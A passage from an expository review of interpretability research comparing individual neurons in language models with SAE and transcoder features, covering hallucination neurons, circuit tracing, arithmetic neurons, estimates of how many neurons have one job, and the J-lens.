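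Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated much of this on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Detection worked again, with nine neurons in Gemma giving an AUC of 0.81 on trivia and eight giving 0.97 on biomedical questions, although four gave only 0.63 on questions from web searches. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so their probes may partly have detected refusals.

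The causal effect was much weaker. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant difference. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounts for only about one percentage point of the drop. The direction of the change is also odd, because zeroing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. Doubling their activations lowered accuracy slightly too. Cavus and colleagues take the significant effect as support for the original causal claim, but it seems to show only that the neurons have some effect on the model's answers. They didn't repeat the tests of compliance, where Gao and colleagues had found clearer effects.

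Cavus and colleagues also found that the probe could have selected other neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected across the three question sets in Gemma, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron it left out. If two neurons always have the same activation, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The probe's penalty is also the same, because the absolute values add up to 1 either way, so a tiny difference in the data can decide which neuron gets the weight. A penalty on squared weights is lower when the two neurons share the weight, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5. When the researchers switched to that penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top-ranked ones. Nine neurons may therefore be enough to predict many of Gemma's hallucinations on trivia, but a different nine would probably do about as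 well.

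## Do neurons do as well as learned features when the two are compared on equal terms?

In most comparisons, learned features start with two advantages over neurons. They are trained to be sparse, and each fires in only one direction, whereas a gated neuron is slightly active on almost every token and its activation can be positive or negative. Researchers can give neurons the same advantages by keeping only the strongest activations for each token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. They can also compare neurons and features inside circuits, which are groups of connected units that produce a behaviour. This comparison shows more than a probe does because it tests whether the model uses the units.

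### Tracing a circuit

Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs the start of a sentence, such as *The parents*, with one that differs only in number, *The parent*. Harder examples put a second noun before the verb, as in *The secretaries near the cars*. They measured agreement as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, which for *The parents* is *are* minus *is*. The procedure has four steps.

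1. Give each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the logit difference.
2. Keep the k units with the highest scores. The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two units.
3. Set all other units to their averages and check whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour.
4. Set only the circuit's units to their averages and check whether the behaviour disappears.

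The third step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_full is the logit difference in the intact model, D_none is the difference with every unit at its average, and D_circuit is the difference with only the circuit intact. The fourth step uses the same formula with the circuit removed, and the result is called completeness, although the best value is 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 without it. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1. Arora and colleagues chose units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

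### Why neurons had seemed to need larger circuits

Earlier work on circuits compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not with neurons. Using neurons instead of these coordinates made the circuits far smaller, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The rest of the gap came from how researchers calculated the attribution scores.

The usual method was integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had also used to find knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues moved the neuron's activation from its value on *The parent*, rather than from zero, to its value on *The parents*. They estimated the average slope of the logit difference along this path from ten points, each of which needs a separate backward pass. The estimates tend to be noisy in deep networks.

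RelP (relevance patching) needs one backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues describe it in *RelP* (2025), and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. RelP takes the slope from a simplified model that matches the original on the current input. The simplified model holds three things fixed: the factor by which each normalising step rescales the residual stream, the attention weights, and the ratio of SiLU(z) to z in each neuron. The rest is linear, except that each gated neuron still multiplies its gate value by its up value.

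That product would distort the scores. If the residual stream grows by 1%, the gate and up values both grow by 1%, so the activation grows by about 2%. A neuron with an activation of 5.7 would therefore pass a total score of 11.4 back to its inputs, and the error would double again at every MLP layer along the path. RelP corrects this by halving the slope at each product.

*RelP* reports that, across eight models from four families, its method predicts the effect of swapping activations between prompts more accurately than an older approximation based on slopes. With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement, about the same as the number of SAE features needed. They ran the final tests on the original model, so the simplifications can't have inflated the circuits' results. Neurons also came close to SAE features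 in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weaker connections, they had to keep roughly 100,000 to stay above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

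To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first identify Texas and then its capital, Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to find a circuit with these two steps. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers chose 23 with informative descriptions, which Transluce's automatic method had written earlier. They sorted the 23 into six groups that matched the steps in Anthropic's circuit: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

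They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's first choice in a way that fitted their labels, but intervening on the "state" group didn't change it. The researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose a multiplier for each group, so this is better evidence that the labelled neurons do what their labels suggest than that the other 234 are equally readable.

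They also ran a test that involved less selection, using all 50 questions in their data set. They took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution score, in layer 23, and varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value. Changing this one neuron could switch the model's top prediction from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from *Austin* to *Texas*. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, but they had chosen neurons by their descriptions or by what activated them, not by their contribution to the answer.

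### Scoring neurons with a benchmark for SAEs

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, as if each neuron were a learned feature. In one version they kept only the ten largest activations for each token. The table gives some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

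| Units | Description score | Absorption (lower is better) | Sparse probing | Separating correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.104 |
| Neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.041 |
| Neurons, top ten per token | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| Neurons in a random model | 0.679 | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.004 |

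The description score measures how well a language model can predict where a unit is active from the unit's description. The last column measures whether removing a few units can break a classifier's misleading link between two concepts, such as gender and profession. Ye and colleagues conclude that the differences are small. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

The differences between neurons and SAE features look larger when both are compared with the random model. Its neurons already have a description score of 0.679. Unfiltered neurons in the trained model score only 0.03 higher, while SAE features score 0.10 higher. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of that gap, but their probing score then falls below the random model's. The neurons' perfect absorption score also means little, because the random model's neurons score almost as well. However, the test counted only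 positive activations as active, which leaves out the negative pole of each neuron.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each was. The rater found no clear pattern in the top ten texts for 36 of the neurons, 32 of the neurons restricted to their top activations, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. So SAE features did no better than neurons, and both did badly. Dunefsky and colleagues had found a clear pattern in most SAE features, though in a different model and with different raters. These counts depend so much on the rater that they are mainly useful for comparisons within a study.

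Neurons and learned features can get similar scores and still be different units. Ye and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar output vector in a transcoder. Only 5.7% of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while 41% had none above 0.3. But they searched only for vectors pointing the same way as the neuron's, so a transcoder feature that copied the neuron's negative pole would have counted as a mismatch.

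### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with both poles and found much more overlap. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same pole. In most of the 13 public transcoders they studied, these features form a distinct cluster. Neuron features fire when their neurons are highly active, but only about a third as often as the neurons do, because many of the neurons' weaker activations don't trigger them.

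Neuron features usually make up a small share of a transcoder's features but fire far more often than the rest. The middle columns below are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cut-off of 0.6. The last column averages over the second half of the layers, with a cut-off of 0.7.

| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
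| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise this as over half of activations in late layers. By the stricter measure in the last column, the share exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Even a quarter would be a lot, though, because transcoders aren't explicitly trained to copy neurons.

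Neuron features also tend to reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, which is close to the layer's 20,480 poles, and just under half of the matched features were neuron features. These results help explain the low overlap between SAEs that Paulo and Belrose found. In a pair of SAEs trained on the same layer's output, 83% of the features that matched neurons recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others.

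These transcoders used the TopK rule. The result was very different with JumpReLU, which keeps any feature whose activation exceeds a learned threshold. Of the 262,000 features in a JumpReLU transcoder, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features were therefore stable without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what they are. Google's public transcoders for Gemma 3 also use JumpReLU, so the claim that stable features are mostly neurons shouldn't be extended to them.

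A transcoder can produce the right output without computing it the way the MLP layer does. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons did better than the whole transcoder.

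Neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term for each neuron. But a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should also match part of that sum, and the low score suggests that few of the other features do. The test covers only very small changes to the input, so it is still unclear whether the other features predict the effects of larger interventions.

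### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried replacing each layer's output with the contributions of its strongest neurons, usually between 32 and 128 poles per token. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. The model's next-token probabilities then stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, though the reconstruction error was still much higher. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour. That may be true, but some of the neurons' advantage could come from the map, because they trained it partly to preserve the model's probabilities and didn't adjust the transcoders in the same way.

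In all eight models tested, the best single neuron pole did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs. Transcoders did better mostly on tasks that involved recognising word pairs such as "social security", so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The examples without the pair contained only one of its words, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising either word alone.

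A single neuron separated the pairs from these near misses with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. A single transcoder feature did about as well as the eight neurons. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron never did. These results agree with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that several ambiguous neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them can identify alone.

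The size of the advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder matched 21.7% of pairs and another 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. The advantage may also depend on how many neurons the model has. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers consist of many blocks, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. Neurons in those blocks matched 20.1% of pairs.

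Neurons are also less consistent at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a language model could match passages to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but their scores fell much more than those of transcoder features when the passages came from the whole range.

Neuron features also play a smaller role in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for an average of 22% of activations in the first half of the layers, compared with 53% in the second. In every transcoder tested, they make up at most a third of the circuit units in the first third of the layers. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

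In one small example, some transcoder features were more specific than the active neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to *red* and *transparent*, another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding word fragments such as *ted*. A TopK transcoder had two features that combined a few of these neurons and fired only on *red*. A Google transcoder for the same layer only copied the three neurons, including the one that responds to both *red* and *transparent*. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the more specific features. A later layer could respond to the combination of neurons, but they haven't shown that one does.

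### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In some cases, the model itself clearly uses the group of neurons as a unit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

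The addition takes place mainly in the MLP layer of layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues first trained a set of 16 directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, so that copying the values along them from one prompt to another also transfers the answer. They then measured how much of each neuron's output vector w lies within these directions:

ω = (length of the part of w within the directions) / (length of w)

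A random vector in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in the second test involved two large numbers, so a few neurons outside the 28 probably matter for large sums.

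The activation of each of the 28 neurons repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, a neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, where the sum n corresponds to an angle of 360° × n / period. Their output vectors, scaled by their activations, add up to a vector at the right angle, so no single neuron has to give that angle by itself.

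The different periods complement each other. Sums of 22 and 23 are easy to confuse on the circle with period 100, where they are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Only two of the 28 neurons have period 2, and when Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the right one.

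A neuron's gate and up values often respond to different parts of a question. In questions about time, one period-5 neuron has a gate value that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and an up value that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two values, so it responds to "six hours after 15:00". About 17 of the 28 neurons split the question between gate and up in this way for months, weekdays and hours.

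Someone who saw only the texts that activate these neurons might well call them polysemantic. One of them responds to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. Someone who knows the arithmetic can see that these are all the same computation. But the researchers understood the neurons by first finding the directions that carry the sum, so this is a success for neurons and learned directions together.

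The same neurons also appear in transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for this layer and found that most features that write the sum were neuron features. Removing all 87 such features in the widest of Llama Scope's two transcoders reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may add differently.

### Building units from groups of neurons

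If the useful unit is often a small group of neurons, researchers can search for groups directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They recorded a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

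A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group by giving every neuron a positive or negative weight, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Y records how strongly each group is present at each token. Its entries can't be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. The activations on *Saturday*, for example, might be the sum of a group for days and a group for weekends. Y also shows which tokens each group came from.

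Shafran and colleagues tested the neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The groups detected the concepts in their descriptions about as well as public SAEs did and steered the models' text better. They often steered as well as or better than the difference in means, which needs labelled examples. There were only 100 groups per layer, so the tests might have been easier for them if they represented broader concepts than a typical SAE feature. But SAEs with the same number of features, trained on the same activations, also did worse than the groups.

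In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Saturday raised the logit of *Saturday* by 2.4 and that of *Sunday* by 0.7, and slightly lowered the other five. A core neuron would be much easier to interpret as a neuron for days of the week than as one for Saturday.

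Shafran and colleagues tried at most 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the tens of thousands of features in a typical SAE, so it is unclear whether their method could find something as specific as a single phrase. Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons on concepts that specific.

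## How many neurons in current models have one main job?

Neurons could match learned features in most comparisons even if half of each were unreadable, so those comparisons don't show how many neurons are readable. In October 2026, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated this directly from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

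In the small samples he has looked at more closely, Cammarata puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, judging by strong activations. Since 97 is the sum of 90 and 7, this figure probably reflects whether a pole's jobs are related at all, which is an easier test to meet. He treats the numbers as rough and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

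The estimate is also for poles, not neurons. If a neuron's positive pole fires for rivers and its negative pole for tax law, the neuron has two unrelated jobs but counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two different jobs. Counting poles separately is reasonable, but saying that 90% of neurons have one job would be a stronger claim.

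### How weak an activation counts

Cammarata says the cut-off for weak activations is a big factor in the estimate. One neuron in his essay fires for Donald Trump and, more weakly, for people connected with him and for MAGA hats. The *Titanic* neuron also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. The invented counts below show how different cut-offs would affect the results for a neuron like that over a million tokens.

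| Activations counted | *Titanic* (activation 10) | Voyages and steam engines (activation 4) | Anything else (activation 1 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongest 0.1% of tokens | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Strongest 3% of tokens | 100 | 2,000 | 27,900 |

The neuron has one job if the cut-off is half the maximum. Among the strongest 0.1% of tokens, it has one job with related offshoots, and among the strongest 3%, it mostly has no identifiable job. A fixed percentile therefore counts against neurons that respond to rare subjects. Cammarata would rather judge each neuron by its own sparsity and range than apply one standard to all. That seems sensible for this neuron, but it gives the auditor more freedom to choose a cut-off that leaves out tokens that don't fit the pattern.

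### What counts as one job

The estimate also depends on how broadly an auditor defines a job. In Cammarata's example, the auditor could count closely related idioms in two languages as one job or two.

The cat-and-car neuron from InceptionV1 has one job if it really detects V shapes. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a news report on the essay, adds some evidence that it does. It reports that fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes tend to suppress it. Nobody would have predicted flames from "cats and cars", so these results support the V-shape reading more than another explanation of the original images would.

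But a neuron's single job can be broad. In another experiment that DeepTech深科技 describes, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. He then found neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, instead of neurons for curves at particular angles. If detecting each of these patterns counts as one job, the share of neurons with one job stays high even though a researcher learns much less about the image from each neuron.

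A tool can also misdescribe a neuron that has one job. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado. A neuron can help predict *Colorado* only at the token before it, and in "Boulder, Colorado" that token is a comma. The strongest activations of such a neuron would then fall on commas. A tool that used only the preceding text would show towns and commas, so "commas" would be a natural description, but it would fail when tested on ordinary commas. "Commas after towns in Colorado" would be more accurate, but only "*Colorado* is likely to come next" would also predict that the neuron fires after "Denver is the capital of".

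The Colorado neuron also has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so an auditor could call this second job related or unrelated to the first.

### Removing the weak activations

Ignoring weak activations is justified only if the model makes little use of them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the router in each layer picks experts that have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

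The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss were 2.00, a rise of 2.9% would take it to 2.058. The typical value of p (its geometric mean) would fall from e^(−2.00), or 13.5%, to e^(−2.058), or 12.8%.

Removing so many activations could have done much more damage. If a layer's activations followed a bell curve around zero, the strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the sum of their squares, and zeroing the rest would remove most of the layer's activity. The small rise in loss suggests that, on each token, a few strong activations account for most of the layer's effect on the model's predictions.

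The 92.2% excludes the layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. That is still a small share, and inneratom-ai has repeated the test on other models.

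An average can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate and up values are both negative. Such activations are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest would tend to drop them. In the *again* neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined, only these activations made sense in terms of the neuron's output.

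Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't show that each neuron has one job. Superposition works best when features are rare, so a layer full of polysemantic neurons could also have only a few strong activations at a time. The test mainly supports judging the average neuron by its strong activations.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's jobs by first tracing the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They then clustered these subcircuits into groups they call modes.

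Clustering a neuron's subcircuits can give a different number of modes from grouping the texts. For example, the neuron that adds *John* for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel could have one mode or two, depending on how much the clustering relies on the earlier or later neurons in its subcircuits. The earlier neurons might be about computer security in one case and the Bible in the other, while the later neurons might treat *John* the same in both.

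Tigges and colleagues found that a majority of neurons have either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. "A majority" is a weaker claim than 90%, and it includes neurons with minor modes that have little effect overall. This is a good description of what a neuron usually does, but a mode with 2% of the neuron's total effect could still be the only one that matters in a particular text, such as a story about a tornado.

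Researchers who group a neuron's firings by the text they occur in find more senses. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that their method splits into one cluster for causes and another for prepositions. Words such as *from* and *for* can introduce a cause and are also prepositions, so the same computation might well serve both clusters. The studies being compared also used different models, so the difference in counts doesn't come only from the method.

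Tigges and colleagues' random-direction baselines matter because clustering finds groups in almost any data. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the small number of modes per neuron would reflect how the method draws its boundaries.

The router could also reduce the number of modes, because an expert neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If those tokens were mostly computer code, the neuron would have little chance to fire on anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens they receive. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, so much of the selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens.

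The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The sorted tokens are still a fair basis for judging an expert neuron, since the model only uses the neuron on the tokens it receives. But because of the sorting, results for expert neurons may not carry over to dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. This doesn't affect the 90% estimate, which comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model.

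### Predicting and imitating a neuron

Descriptions of neurons have improved since 2023, partly because AI agents can now run experiments. According to DeepTech深科技, the agents in Cammarata's project look at a neuron's activations, propose an explanation, check the neuron's connections and search for counterexamples. GPT-4 had mainly summarised examples that researchers gave it.

Tigges and colleagues gave the agents' descriptions to a judge model and asked it whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. If half the passages were random, guessing would score 50%. But random text makes the test easy, because a broad description like "places in the American West" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" would.

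DeepTech深科技 reports a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Using only the descriptions, agents wrote new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that shouldn't. With equal numbers of both, the accuracy would be (76 + 89) / 2, or 82.5%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how precise the descriptions are. The result is still good. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's best descriptions, only 64% of the texts that fitted them produced any activation above zero.

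A neuron's description should also predict how strongly it fires at each token. To test this, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, concentrating on the range where it fires strongly. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered:

share recovered = (damage without the neuron − damage with simulated activations) / (largest reduction in damage possible)

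The score is higher because it is a percentage of the recoverable damage rather than of all the damage. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid 58.4 units. Counting only recoverable damage is reasonable when the test covers only strong activations, because no description could restore what the test leaves out. But the 73% isn't directly comparable with the ablation score that Bills and colleagues used, which wasn't adjusted this way.

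Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but the description could still leave out other things. For example, a model that knew only that the Colorado neuron responds to Colorado could write text that activates it more strongly than anything in the corpus, without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

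All these results depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model is given something unfamiliar, and suggests testing the descriptions on random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, jailbreaks, and tasks whose rules appear only in the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The interpretability illusion in BERT gives some reason to worry, since meanings that looked clear in one data set disappeared in others.

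### Translating output vectors with the J-lens

In their first post, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, so they needed a way to translate an output vector into words. The simplest way is to compare the vector with the model's stored vector for each token, as Geva and colleagues did. But every later layer also processes the neuron's output, so its effect on the next word can differ from what this comparison suggests.

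The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, one nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J for that layer:

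J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

token scores for w = U · J · w

where h is the residual stream, w is a neuron's output vector and U holds the stored vector for each token. The average includes effects on later positions in the text as well as the current one.

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, and the stored vectors were (1, 0) for *door* and (0, 1) for *John*. Comparing an output vector of (1, 0) directly with these would give *door*. But if a nudge in that direction moves the final layer by (0.5, 1) on average, the scores are 0.5 for *door* and 1 for *John*, so the J-lens gives *John*.

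*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, an older method that doesn't use J. The review adds that the J-lens finds the variables in a computation but mostly doesn't show how the model computes them. A concept with no one-word name may also be hard to recognise in a list of tokens.

The averaging is another weakness, because some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations into clusters and calculates a separate J for each. It then combines these Js using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor translations. Even a good average can be wrong for a particular prompt, so Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

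### How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job, because the 1% covers only concepts added at the same time. It leaves out a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs but adds *John* every time, and one that adds rivers with its positive pole and something unrelated with its negative pole. The result suggests that someone who reads an output vector as one concept will rarely miss another, at least among concepts that show up in such a search.

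They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that models represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next. If so, a researcher would need a different dictionary for each layer and couldn't easily tell whether neurons in layers 12 and 20 were adding the same thing. Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests this directly. If a vector from layer 12 has the same effect when added at layer 20, the representation hasn't changed much between those layers.

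The transformer's design makes stable meanings across layers plausible, because whatever a neuron adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Layers 13 and 20 can both use the same contribution, which would be harder if each needed it encoded differently. Geva and colleagues found that early-layer neurons almost never promoted the actual next word. If meanings are fairly stable, differences in encoding between layers may explain less of this result, and those neurons may have been adding something other than the next word.

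Facts were harder to locate in single neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls them through several readable paths. To recall who wrote the fourth Gospel, a model might use one path through neurons for the apostles and another through the sequence Matthew, Mark, Luke, so removing either would leave the other. Shone and Dunlap consider the facts readable because the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, but "related" is a loose standard. Many neurons active on a question about the Gospels will relate to religion whether or not they help with the answer, so it would be natural to compare the neurons that help with active ones that make no difference.

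### Why the figures were so low in 2023

Cammarata contrasts his estimate with two results from 2023, one of them from a project he started at OpenAI. Almost every factor that could affect these figures differs between them.

| Result | Unit | Activations considered | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, GPT-2 XL: 1.7% | Whole neuron | Top excerpts and random ones | Neurons whose description explains over half the variance |
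| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model: median of 0 out of 14 | Whole neuron | Whole range | How well one interpretation fits |
| Cammarata, Qwen3-32B: about 90% | Pole | Mostly strong ones | Poles with one main job, allowing related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: a majority | Whole neuron | Mostly strong ones | Neurons with one mode, or one that has most of the effect |
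| Shone and Dunlap: about 1% or fewer | Output vector | Sampled cases | Cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

Better tools explain some of the gap. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct help show how much, because they used a better describer and separate poles but kept the 2023 type of score. The average score was 0.61 with a specially trained simulator and 0.38 with an ordinary one. A description needs a score of about 0.71 to explain half the variance. If no score is negative, an average of 0.38 means that at most 54% of poles (0.38 / 0.71) can reach that level, and an average of 0.61 means that at most 86% can. Reaching either limit would require all the other poles to score exactly zero, so the real shares must be well below these limits. Better descriptions and separate poles therefore probably wouldn't produce a figure near 90%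 under the old standard, at least in that model.

Separating the poles can't explain much of the low 2023 figure, because GPT-2's neurons have no separate gate and hardly ever go far below zero, so they have only one pole worth describing. Separating the poles matters more for current models.

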